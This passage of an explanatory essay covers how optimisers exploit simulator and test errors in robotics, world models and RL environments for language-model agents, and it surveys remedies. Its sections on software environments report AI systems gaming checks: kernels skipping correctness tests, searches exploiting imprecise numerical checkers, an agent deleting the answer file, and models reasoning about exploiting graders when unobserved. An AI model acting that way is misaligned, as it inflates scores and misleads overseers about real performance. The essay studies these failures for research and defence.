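A simpler experiment tested the explanation. An agent moved around a flat area with known dynamics, in training runs of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its estimates of Q grew without limit, and it ended up ignoring the rewards and heading for an arbitrary point at the edge of its reach. The researchers then supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of states during training, and the agent learned the task. A practical version of this correction trains several estimates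 of Q and uses the lowest. With the true dynamics, it scored 101.6 on the hopper's medium data and 101.2 on the walker's.

Exploitation can't explain these failures, because simulated and real scores are identical when the simulator is perfect. The optimiser still moved towards an edge because of errors in its own estimates of future reward. So if a policy fails after short training runs in a world model, the failure alone isn't evidence that the policy exploited the model.

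Running the finished policy in the world model for a full-length episode can help an engineer separate the two causes. A policy that was only maximising inflated estimates should do badly in the world model as well as in reality, while one that exploits the world model will do well there and badly in reality.

Edge-of-reach states do not explain the vanishing fireballs, because Ha and Schmidhuber's evolutionary algorithm used no estimate of future reward. It scored policies on how long they survived in complete simulated games. The methods of Liu and Jiang and their colleagues also judge each simulated attempt by its outcome, without such an estimate. Amigo and colleagues' method does use one, but the generated video showed the box teleporting, which is a simulator error regardless of the estimates. In Yin and colleagues' account of prolonged training, the score in the world model itself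 went up.

Short runs also avoid this problem if the program doesn't have to guess what comes after them. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divided the task of packaging a phone into four stages. It started short simulated runs from recorded states at the beginning of each stage and rewarded the policy for completing that stage. The real-world success rate rose from 30 to 75 per cent.

Sims and colleagues treat errors in the world model as a separate problem. They found little sign of it in their benchmark, where the learned models were very accurate and did not predict rewards larger than the true ones. Video models of robots handling objects are much less accurate, so exploitation of model errors is a more likely cause of failure there.

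## Software environments and simulated users for language-model agents

Companies train language models to act as agents that write and run programs, look things up and deal with customers. Much of this training is reinforcement learning in software environments. A programming environment might have a sandbox, which is an isolated computer where the agent can edit files and run commands, and a test suite, which checks whether the agent's code gives the right output. In customer-service training, a second language model plays the customer.

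These environments are also simulators, since each stands in for a real task, such as fixing software that people will use. The simulated score S is the score on the tests, and the real score R is how well the same work would serve the people who need it. The tests are accurate only for behaviour that their builders foresaw. If they run a sorting program on fifty lists, a program that merely stores the fifty right answers will pass. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a sandbox whose scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, so the agent is rewarded for completing it even if a person would have wanted it to stop.

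All four kinds of edge have counterparts here:

- The permitted space has limits on time, computing budget and length of conversation. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), where agents repair scientific programs, a run that hits its budget can score zero, just like a failed repair.
- The tests cover some inputs and not others, and a simulated customer may have learned from conversations of only one kind or period.
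- A numerical checker rounds its numbers, or tests a requirement at only some of the points where it should hold.
- The agent's work meets the scoring code at a seam. The program-repair system that deleted the file of correct answers exploited a seam of this kind.

### Exploited checkers

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics chips. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Some of these speed-ups came from a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the check that their answers were correct. Sakana AI acknowledged the flaw after outside programmers tested the kernels.

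The score was a speed-up, the standard version's running time divided by the new kernel's, which made a search especially likely to exploit the flaw. A correct kernel's speed-up is limited because the chip still has to do the arithmetic. A kernel that skips the work has almost no limit on its speed-up, so it will usually outrank every correct one. A pass-or-fail test favours cheating less, since a solution that cheats scores no higher than a correct one.

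In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), automated searches sometimes exploited imprecise numerical checkers instead of solving the mathematical problem. The searches ran on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write programs and evolves the best of them. The problems asked for a mathematical object with good numerical properties, such as one that satisfies an inequality with a good constant.

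A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a function f must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at every multiple of 0.001. The function

f(x) = −sin²(1000πx)

is exactly zero at all of those points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. The remedy is a checker that can be wrong only by being too strict. If the slope of f is never steeper than K and the points are a distance h apart, f can fall by at most Kh/2 between a point and the nearest gap's middle. The checker can therefore demand a value of at least Kh/2 at every point. Here K is 1000π, so the function would need a value of about 1.57 at each point, and it fails. Interval arithmetic deals with rounding in the same spirit: the program carries an upper and a lower limit for every number and accepts a claim only if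 it holds for the whole range.

Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet data can "supercharge existing failure modes". They cite language models that manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better, and an agent that feigned success by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game.

Language models may be good at finding a simulator's errors, partly because they can read and reason about code. A model that understands the scoring code could go straight to a distant error that gradient ascent might never find. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites earlier work in which models trained on coding environments wrote in their reasoning that they intended to exploit the reward.

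### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has a language model play a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. The agent can look up and change records, and it succeeds if it leaves the database in the expected state and tells the customer everything required. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

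The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five runs with a simulated customer the agent completed successfully, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent by design. With people in the United States, the rate was 45.2 per cent overall, 50.6 per cent with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers therefore gave about the right average for the first group but overestimated the agent's success rate with the second by about 11 percentage points.

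Errors on some groups of tasks were larger than the averages suggest, and they went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0 per cent of the time. Chance may explain part of the first gap, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to measure simulated success. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task will still fail all five runs about a third of the time.

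Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 per cent. These simulated users were wordier and more polite than people and supplied more of the needed details at once, which the researchers call an "easy mode" for the agent. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded less often with four models built specially to imitate people or play roles than it did with people, but the researchers put this down to the models' poor handling of complex instructions. Prompting one model to behave more like the people in the study improved some features but made its overall resemblance to them worse.

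Inflated scores distort a comparison between agents only if some agents gain more than others. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do. They had six simulated users replay, with nine agents, 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents to make things such as web apps and games. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of agents in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The best simulated user scored 0.67, with about 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order. Another, based on a newer and larger model, scored 0.44, with about 26 pairs in the right order. The reference ranking is also imperfect, because a language model inferred the real users' satisfaction from their messages.

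Some of the errors occurred because simulated users approved work too readily. In one session, a person had asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both images and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". Simulated users also did some of the agents' work. One identified a programming mistake and told the agent how to fix it, whereas the real user had only complained that the picture was not updating.

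Common measures of a simulated user's quality can miss these faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told some simulated users to approve broken work, and these users almost always scored higher than normal ones on one existing set of measures. None of the four existing sets they tried reliably detected a simulated user that favoured a particular agent.

### What training against a simulated user achieves

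The agents in these comparisons had not been optimised against the simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small language model against simulated users, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another, the learned user, was the same model after further training on what real people had written to chatbots. Two other language models judged each conversation and supplied the reward.

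They then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and choose the better reply at each turn. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100 and the people's choices.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with learned user | Score with a second learned user | People prefer it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | – |
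| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with learned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the simulated score by 20 points, but people liked the resulting assistant no better than the original. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a small real gain is possible. Training with the learned user did produce an assistant that people preferred. Gains with simulated users therefore do not always carry over to real ones.

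Suh and colleagues suggest that the role-playing user's predictable, cooperative messages exposed the assistant to only a narrow range of conversations. Using larger models to play the user brought no significant improvement, while a larger learned user made the trained assistant better. The judges may also have contributed, because the same two judges supplied both the rewards and the scores in the table. That might help explain why the assistant trained with the role-playing user still gained 12 points with both learned users, a gain people did not notice. Testing with a different simulated user showed that part of the 20-point gain was not real, but the gain measured in that test still overstated the real one.

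### Whether variety helps

Training an agent in many environments reduces what it can gain by exploiting a quirk in any one of them, just as randomising friction and mass does in robotics. Results with simulated users partly support this. When Suh and colleagues gave the role-playing user real opening messages and a range of personalities, the trained assistant beat the original in 61.3 per cent of comparisons on a benchmark of real conversations, up from 55.4 per cent without these changes. The assistant trained with the learned user won 68.4 per cent, so variety generated by a language model didn't fully replace data from people.

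*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with nine simulated users that were not used in their training. Training against a model built to simulate users, instead of the general-purpose GPT-5.5, raised the average score from 26.1 to 29.5, with gains under all nine. All nine were models, so this shows transfer between simulators. In the study by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the MIMESIS model's ranking of agents matched real users' ranking less closely than the other five simulated users' rankings did, so a simulated user that is useful for training agents may be poor for evaluating them.

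Training with a simulated user who is harder to work with doesn't guarantee a more robust agent either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with weak simulated users, which are less forthcoming. On one benchmark, these agents' performance fell less when they moved from a strong user to a weak one, but only because they had done worse with the strong user.

Variety may also encourage a more general kind of exploitation. A model is reward-seeking if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means gaining reward by unintended actions. For example, a model might consider faking its way past some tests, conclude that a grader would probably notice, and do the job properly. This model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, and it might act differently if it expected no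 one to notice.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

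As an invented example, suppose a model is trained with 1,000 updates and could learn either of two strategies instead of doing the task as intended. The first is a trick that works in only one environment. The odds that the model uses it there start at 1 to 100, and each update in that environment raises them by 10 per cent. The second is reward-seeking, whose odds start at one to a million and rise by 2 per cent with every update in any environment. If all the updates take place in the trick's environment, the trick ends up far more likely than reward-seeking. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, only ten updates reinforce the trick, and its odds reach only about 1 to 39. All 1,000 reinforce reward-seeking, and its odds reach about 400 to 1.

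The conclusion depends on the 2 per cent. Doing the task as intended also works in every environment, so training favours reward-seeking only if it gets more reward, which requires a fair number of environments with exploitable flaws. If most environments are sound, or if reasoning about the grader wastes effort, variety should favour doing the task as intended. The number of environments that reward the wrong thing therefore probably matters more than the total number.

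The direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied four versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and another authority, such as its users, liked something else, and then observed which it tried to please. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ. Neither experiment varied only the number of environments, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

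### When the software is the real task

Code written in a sandbox is real code that can run unchanged on a customer's computer, whereas a simulated robot only approximates a physical one. The agents in *ScienceIDE* repair real scientific programs, including one that models ocean chemistry. The environment scores a repair by compiling the changed program and running it. Such an environment has little physics to get wrong, and most of the remaining error lies in what the tests leave out. A more accurate sandbox would not stop an agent from writing code only to pass the tests, so exploitation here often looks more like specification gaming than like exploiting an inaccurate simulator.

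Formal mathematics has an even smaller gap between training and real use. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a proof that passes in training is just as valid outside it. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what the mathematicians meant to ask.

The analogy is also weak where people disagree about the real score. A robot's distance can be measured with a tape, but customer service has no equivalent measure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that people judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures to be successes. They judged 33 per cent of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Their judgement doesn't fully capture R either, because they were playing a role and a customer may be happy with an agent that has broken the shop's rules.

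Lee uses the sim-to-real gap to explain why AI models have advanced much faster in some fields than in others. Go has exact rules, and the program AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself. Programming languages also have exact rules, and Lean extends this to much of mathematics, so skills learned in training on these tasks carry over to real ones. Most other office work involves other people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

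Consistent with this, Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulated user made no significant difference to the trained assistants' results in mathematics and coding, but made a large difference in creative writing, role-playing and editing. Their study is also evidence against the stronger claim that people are almost impossible to simulate, because people preferred an assistant trained with a fairly simple simulated user, which had itself been trained on real conversations.

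Easy checking may explain the pattern as well as easy simulation does. A short story written in training is as real as a program written there, but no test suite can check whether it is good. Lee could reply that the training program would have to simulate the story's reader. The two explanations differ for tasks that involve people but have a clear result, such as selling something. Sales are easy to check because a company can count them exactly, but they are hard to simulate because an agent can practise on simulated buyers only if they buy for the same reasons as real ones.

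## Ways to keep an optimiser where the simulator is reliable

Most remedies address the error e in S = R + e. Engineers can vary the error so that no policy can rely on it, steer the search away from regions where it may be large, correct it, or leave the faulty part out of the simulator. They can also change R by building a machine that tolerates the mistakes a policy learns in simulation.

### Randomising the simulator

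A large simulator error in the optimiser's favour often depends on exact conditions. The simulated Khepera robot needed turns of exactly ninety degrees to circle its room, and a little variation would have thrown it off course. Jakobi and colleagues introduced such variation by adding fresh noise to the sensors and motors at every step. Domain randomisation instead chooses parameters at random and keeps them fixed throughout each run.

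Randomising a robot's mass in the simulator prepares a policy for a heavier robot than expected much better than adding independent noise at every step. The extra mass is present at every step, while the noise largely cancels out. Over 1,000 steps, the average of independent disturbances is only about 3 per cent as large as a typical single one.

To see what randomisation does to the error, suppose copy i of the simulator gives policy x the score

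Sᵢ(x) = R(x) + c(x) + vᵢ(x),

where c(x) is the average error over the whole randomised range and vᵢ(x) is copy i's departure from that average. If vᵢ has a standard deviation of σ, its average over n independent copies has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. With a hundred copies, the varying part shrinks to a tenth, but c(x) stays the same however many copies there are.

The bounding gait scored 10 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the floor gives it an unrealistic push at only a tenth of the friction and stiffness settings, and it scores 3 at the others, its average is 3.7, so the steady gait wins with its score of 8. But if every copy of the simulator has the same fault in its contact code, the bounding gait still averages 10.

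Randomisation can also make a policy too cautious, like the gait that scored 6 on both slippery and rough floors when a gait specialised for the real floor would have scored 10. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) that heavy randomisation has fallen out of favour because it makes policies conservative, and that robot teams now put more effort into measuring the robot accurately.

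### Deciding when a policy has seen enough copies

The SPOTA algorithm of Muratore and colleagues estimates the loss from training on too few random copies, and it does so in rounds:

1. Train a candidate policy on a set of random copies.
2. Draw several new sets of copies. For each set, start from the candidate and train it further to produce a reference policy.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the copies that the reference trained on, with the same starting positions and sensor noise for both. Record how much better the reference does.
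4. Resample these differences many times to estimate an upper limit on their average.
5. Stop if the limit is below a threshold set in advance. Otherwise, repeat with more copies.

Each reference policy has an advantage over the candidate, because it trained on the copies used to compare them. If it still beats the candidate by only a little, training on different copies would gain little. The reference policies must be trained well, however, because a poorly trained one beats the candidate by less than it should, which could make SPOTA stop too early.

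Muratore and colleagues tried the method on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They ran each policy 40 times on the first machine, from eight starting positions, and ten times on the second.

Policies trained on a single model, with the manufacturer's values for every parameter, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines they failed in every cart trial and all but two of the ball trials. Policies trained with randomisation mostly worked there without further training. These included policies from EPOpt, an older method with no such stopping rule, so the experiment is better evidence for randomisation than for SPOTA's stopping rule.

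Some of the failures may not be exploitation, since Muratore and colleagues suspect that a wrong friction value caused the failure on the ball machine.

All the policies lost more on the cart than on the ball machine. The researchers attribute this to effects missing from the model, such as heavy wear on the cart's plastic gear. Randomising the parameters of a model without wear cannot simulate a worn gear, so SPOTA's estimate does not account for it. The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten reference policies and five rounds, it needs 55 training runs to produce one policy.

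### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

With a learned simulator, engineers can train several models on the same recordings and reduce the reward at each simulated step in proportion to how much the models disagree. The policy then scores lower when it goes where the models are unreliable. MOPO, published in 2020, is a well-known algorithm that penalises uncertainty.

The penalty gives a useful guarantee if it is large enough. Let u(x) be the total penalty for policy x, and suppose it is at least as large as the simulator error in either direction. Let x̂ be the policy with the highest penalised score. For any other policy x,

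R(x̂) ≥ S(x̂) − u(x̂) ≥ S(x) − u(x) ≥ R(x) − 2u(x).

Suppose the penalty on each policy is at least as large as the simulator's error for that policy. If a policy that performs well in reality has a penalty of 1 point, the policy the optimiser chooses will perform at most 2 points worse, even if the simulator makes huge errors on other policies.

That condition is hard to meet. In Amigo and colleagues' two world models, the spread among predictions was only 0.67 of the true error in one and 0.28 in the other. These ratios describe predictions, not whole scores, but applying them to the two gaits shows what can go wrong. The steady gait has a simulated score of 8 and an error of 0.5, and the bounding gait has a score of 10 and an error of 7. Subtracting 0.67 times the error leaves the steady gait ahead, 7.7 to 5.3, but subtracting only 0.28 times the error puts the bounding gait ahead, 8.0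 to 7.9.

Multiplying the penalty by a larger constant compensates for a spread between the models' predictions that is too small by the same factor everywhere. It doesn't help where all the models make the same wrong prediction, because the spread there is zero and so is the penalty. Mouret and colleagues avoided this problem in their transferability approach by estimating the mismatch between simulator and reality from real trials.

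Good benchmark results for these penalties are weaker evidence than they seem, because Sims and colleagues traced much of the benefit to the way the penalties handle edge-of-reach states rather than errors in the simulator.

Even a penalty large enough to cover the simulator's errors may exclude the best policy. If the best real policy has a penalty of 3 because it runs faster than anything in the recordings, the optimiser may choose one that is up to 6 points worse. More recordings at high speed would shrink the penalty, but searching the same models more carefully would not.

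### Ending runs that enter badly modelled states

Engineers who know where a simulator is wrong can forbid those states directly. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) did this for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The policy read magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. After training entirely in simulation, it ran on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further adjustment.

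The simulator was generally accurate, but the team knew that it modelled the plasma's behaviour poorly in some regions. They used rewards to discourage the policy from entering these regions, and stopped the simulation with a large negative reward when it met certain conditions. They call this "learned-region avoidance". They used the same technique to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

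Stopping a run works by making the trick unprofitable. If a policy gains g points by entering a forbidden state, would have earned V points in the rest of the run and pays a penalty p, it does better to stay out when

V + p > g.

In the tokamak, a second of perfect control earned 100 points, so stopping early could lose the policy many points. In a task with mostly negative rewards, such as one that subtracts points for every second a robot takes, V is negative. Stopping early then benefits the policy unless p is large enough to outweigh the loss it avoids.

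The team also used the method to deal with a mechanism that their simulator left out. TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero current when the current in a coil changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, but the simulated supplies had only a delay and an offset. Degrave and colleagues knew when the sticking happened, so they could penalise currents near zero without simulating it. The policy learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current, which prevented sticking on the real machine.

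In the basic test, the root-mean-square error was about 0.62 kiloamperes for the plasma current and about 0.75 cm for the plasma's outline. The team had considered 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm reasonable aims. The team had also measured the delays and noise of the real equipment, and had randomised the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile within ranges taken from experiments. These precautions contributed to the result, so it doesn't show how much avoiding the simulator's unreliable regions added.

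Ending runs protects only against faults that somebody has noticed. The boundary also needs a safety margin, because the best permitted policy may well lie right next to it, and a small disturbance could then push the real machine across. Degrave and colleagues warn that a policy trained to avoid dangerous states in simulation is not guaranteed to avoid them in reality. For tokamaks that can't tolerate certain failures, they recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic cut-out.

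### Looking for the simulator's worst errors

The methods so far leave the simulator's errors in place. Engineers can instead correct them with real data, and the data they choose affects which errors are corrected. Retraining the simulator on real runs of policies that exploited its errors, as Amigo and colleagues did with the G1 humanoid, corrects those errors, but a new policy might exploit others.

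*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes searching for errors before a policy exploits them. It treats training a simulator as a two-player game. One player chooses the policy whose real and simulated scores differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to minimise that difference.

Finding the worst policy looks difficult, but the paper shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can do much of the work. It trains a policy in the real system with a new reward, which is the size of the simulator's error at each step. If K is again the most points by which the future score can change per metre of difference between states, every policy in the set considered satisfies

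|R − S| ≤ γK × (the largest total error that any policy can collect),

where the total counts later errors for less. The earlier limit of this form applied to one policy at a time, and this one applies to all of them. If the worst that an error-seeking policy can do is to stay in a place where the error is 1 cm per step, then with K = 10 and a discount factor of 0.99 the limit is 9.9 points.

The method alternates between three steps. A network called the critic learns to tell real next states from simulated ones, the simulator learns to remove the differences, and a policy gathers new data where the critic finds the largest differences. In a simple test, an agent had to cross a windy gap in a wall. The first recordings rarely covered the gap, and the critic correctly identified that the simulator was wrong there.

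The paper then tested five simulated bodies, using training data that under-represented situations such as ground contact and joint limits. In those situations, the method's prediction errors were 1.55 to 2.20 times smaller than a standard model's. On the pendulum, the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive ones fell from 0.178 to 0.081. That is probably worthwhile, since an optimiser might exploit the larger errors. But the standard model learned only from the original biased data, so the comparison shows the combined benefit of better data and the new training objective.

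A further experiment tested whether policies trained in the repaired simulators worked in the paper's "real" environment, which was itself a physics simulation. The error-seeking method and a standard one each took a million steps in that environment, and new policies were then trained only in the learned simulators. Policies from the error-seeking method's simulators came close to the best possible real score on all four tasks, while those from the standard method's simulators failed on three.

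The standard method collected its data with a policy trying to do the task well. Such a policy presumably soon stops visiting states where it does badly, so the simulator can stay wrong about them, and a new optimiser can find them again. Deliberately seeking the simulator's errors avoids this, but would be much riskier on hardware. A policy rewarded for finding those errors may head for hard contacts and extreme speeds, and crashes had no consequences in these experiments. The guarantee also requires finding the policy that exposes the largest errors, which an ordinary search may miss.

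### Tuning the simulator for the result instead of accuracy

An inaccurate simulator can still produce the policy that is best in reality, as long as it gives that policy its highest score. *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adjusting the simulator's parameters to improve the real performance of the policies trained in it.

The robot that pushes off the ground makes a convenient example. Its real score for a push of strength x is 4x − x², which is highest at x = 2. Suppose its simulator computes

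S = 6x − θx²,

where the 6 is wrong and engineers can change only θ. The optimiser will choose x = 3/θ. If the engineers fit θ by least squares to recordings of gentle pushes, spread evenly between 0 and 1, they get θ = 3.5. The optimiser then picks a push of 0.86, with a real score of 2.7.

Tuning for real performance gives θ = 1.5 instead. The optimiser then picks x = 2 and gets the best possible real score of 4. The simulator is worse at predicting gentle pushes and scores the chosen push 2 points too high, but its error has zero slope at x = 2, so the error no longer moves the optimiser away from the best policy.

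To find the right value of θ, the method needs the rate at which the trained policy changes with θ. Here that rate is −x/θ, so a larger θ leads to a weaker push. Real trials show how the real score changes with the push. At θ = 3.5, a slightly stronger push would raise the real score, so the method lowers θ. For a neural network, the calculation assumes that training has reached a peak, where small changes to the policy no longer raise the simulated score, and works out how this peak moves as the simulator's parameters change.

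The original version trained the policy until its performance peaked before each adjustment to the simulator. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* that this is unnecessary if the policy changes fast enough relative to the simulator. They also added a more realistic test to the earlier paper's two small problems. A simulated quadcopter had to hover at a chosen point, and its training simulator began with half the true mass. After tuning, the policy hovered almost as well as possible, although the mass in the training simulator had settled at a value that was still wrong.

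The "real" quadcopter was a second copy of the same simulator with different parameters, so the simulator could be tuned to match it exactly, which may not be possible with actual hardware. Training the policy directly on data from the "real" quadcopter also narrowed the gap, so the experiment does not show that tuning the simulator was the better use of those data. Anand and colleagues list other limits: the calculation takes a lot of computation, requires a smooth simulator and finds only a local optimum.

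A simulator tuned this way may also mislead engineers on any other task. Suppose they reuse the one with θ = 1.5 after adding a penalty of 3 points per unit of push. The best real push is now 0.5, which scores 0.25, but the push that scores highest in the simulator is 1, which scores 0 in reality. The error-seeking game is designed to produce a simulator that scores many policies accurately, so that simulator should be easier to reuse, though it may need far more real data.

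### Leaving detail out

Engineers can eliminate an error by removing the part of the simulator that contains it. In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022), four-legged robots learned to walk to a given point in unfamiliar buildings. One type of simulation calculated the forces on every leg 240 times a second. A simpler type ignored the legs and moved the robot to wherever its commanded speed would take it, unless the move would cause a collision.

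The researchers tested the policies on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot in a large office lobby. They trained three policies in each simulation and ran each one on the same five routes. The table also gives success rates in a virtual copy of the lobby. A near-collision means coming within 20 cm of an obstacle.

| Training simulation | Simulated success | Real success | Commands per run | Near-collisions per run |
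|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg physics in Habitat | 60% | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Leg physics in iGibson | 20% | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Simple motion in Habitat | 93% | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |

Truong and colleagues say that the policies trained with leg physics overfitted to the simulator's inaccuracies. That may be part of the explanation, because a policy trained in a simulation without legs can't exploit errors in how legs are simulated. But the policies trained with leg physics also did badly in the virtual lobby, and those trained in iGibson did much better in reality than in simulation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had exploited the simulator's errors.

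The policies trained in the detailed simulation had less practice, which explains at least as much of the difference in results. The simpler simulation ran so fast that its policies had about ten times as many steps of experience in less than half the training time. An experiment with equal numbers of steps would help separate the two causes. Boston Dynamics does not publish the software that moves Spot's legs, so the detailed simulation also modelled the wrong controller, and its extra detail was unlikely to help.

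Simplifying worked because the real robot already had a reliable walking controller. Truong and colleagues later used 6,000 measurements to add back the difference between the speed they commanded and the speed Spot reached, which made the robot's paths more efficient. They say accurate physics is still essential for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers.

Morgenstein and colleagues suggest using a simple simulator first, then an accurate one. They work on Apollo, a large humanoid robot made by Apptronik, and argue that realistic limits make learning especially hard for heavy robots. A robot twice as tall needs joints about 16 times as stiff to hold itself up, but its motors supply only about 8 times the torque. Reinforcement learning explores by randomly changing the robot's joint targets, and in the taller robot these changes use up the available torque twice as fast.

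They first trained a walking policy in a simulator without joint friction, delays or limits on torque. A second network learned to predict the robot's next pose from this policy's behaviour. They then trained a new policy in an accurate simulator, rewarding it for following the predicted poses, and ran that policy on the real Apollo robot.

Only the motion passes from the simple simulator to the accurate one. A policy can use impossible torque to produce a motion, but the final policy has to reproduce it with realistic motors. If it can't, engineers find out before the robot moves. The failed flip of Kang and colleagues' one-legged robot suggests that the final policy will sometimes fail to reproduce the motion. The paper reports a single successful case and no comparison with ordinary training, so for now it is useful mainly as an argument.

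Morgenstein and colleagues also describe an organisational drawback of making a simulator accurate. A team that has spent months matching one simulator to a robot can rarely do the same for another, so it depends on a single engine and whatever faults that engine has.

### Making the real machine more forgiving

A small error in a simulated table's height can ruin a real grasp. A rigid gripper that tries to go 6 mm below the surface of a table presses on it with a force of

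F = k × 6 mm,

where k is the combined stiffness of the arm and gripper. At 100 newtons per millimetre, the force would be 600 newtons, enough to trigger a safety stop on many robots. At 1 newton per millimetre, it would be 6 newtons, and the gripper could simply bend and carry on.

In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) tested this idea by training a policy with a rigid simulated gripper and fitting a flexible one only on the real robot. With the real table 6 mm higher than expected, the flexible gripper lifted the object in 63.3 per cent of trials, compared with 36.7 per cent for a rigid one. Safety stops fell from 53.3 to 16.7 per cent.

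These percentages are consistent with 30 trials per gripper. If there were 30, the fall in safety stops is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the rise in lifts is a little less certain.

The flexible gripper improved the result even though it made the simulator a less accurate description of the robot. It changed R, so that a policy with a small positioning error lost less of its real score. This takes little work, because the simulation and the policy stay the same. But a soft gripper only tolerates errors of a few millimetres. A policy that relies on an object jumping into its hand will fail with any gripper, and a very soft gripper would presumably be bad at lifting heavy objects or doing precise work.

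Software can provide similar flexibility. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Dynamic Compliance Tuning for Industrial Insertion* (2024) describes a robot that fits parts together with less than 0.1 mm of clearance. One network plans the force and motion, and another continually adjusts how readily the arm gives way when it meets resistance. Unlike a rubber finger, which is always equally soft, the arm can be stiff in free space and soft on contact.

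### Matching the remedy to the edge

Randomising friction would not have stopped the hiders from running away across the endless floor, because the floor was endless in every copy of the simulator. The table lists remedies for each kind of edge.

| Kind of edge | Remedies likely to help | Remedies likely to do little |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the permitted space, such as a missing wall or a lens of any size | Add the limit, or end runs that cross it | Randomised physics; more accurate physics |
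| Limit of the data or tests, such as fireballs that vanish in a learned game | Penalise uncertainty at first, then collect real data there | More training in the same simulator |
| Breakdown of the numerical method, such as free energy from overlapping bodies | Correct the method, end runs with impossible motion, or leave the contact out | A penalty based on models that share the same method |
| Seam in the software, such as a game's own AI taking over | Repair the code and check what the policy did | Randomised friction and mass; measurements of the real robot |

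The remedies also suit different stages of a project. Before any real trials, engineers can randomise what they haven't measured and exclude what they know to be wrong. Once they can run policies on the machine, they can use real data to find out which of those precautions were unnecessary. A drone that has flown safely at 10 m/s no longer needs a penalty for flying at that speed.

### Testing on another simulator and on the real machine

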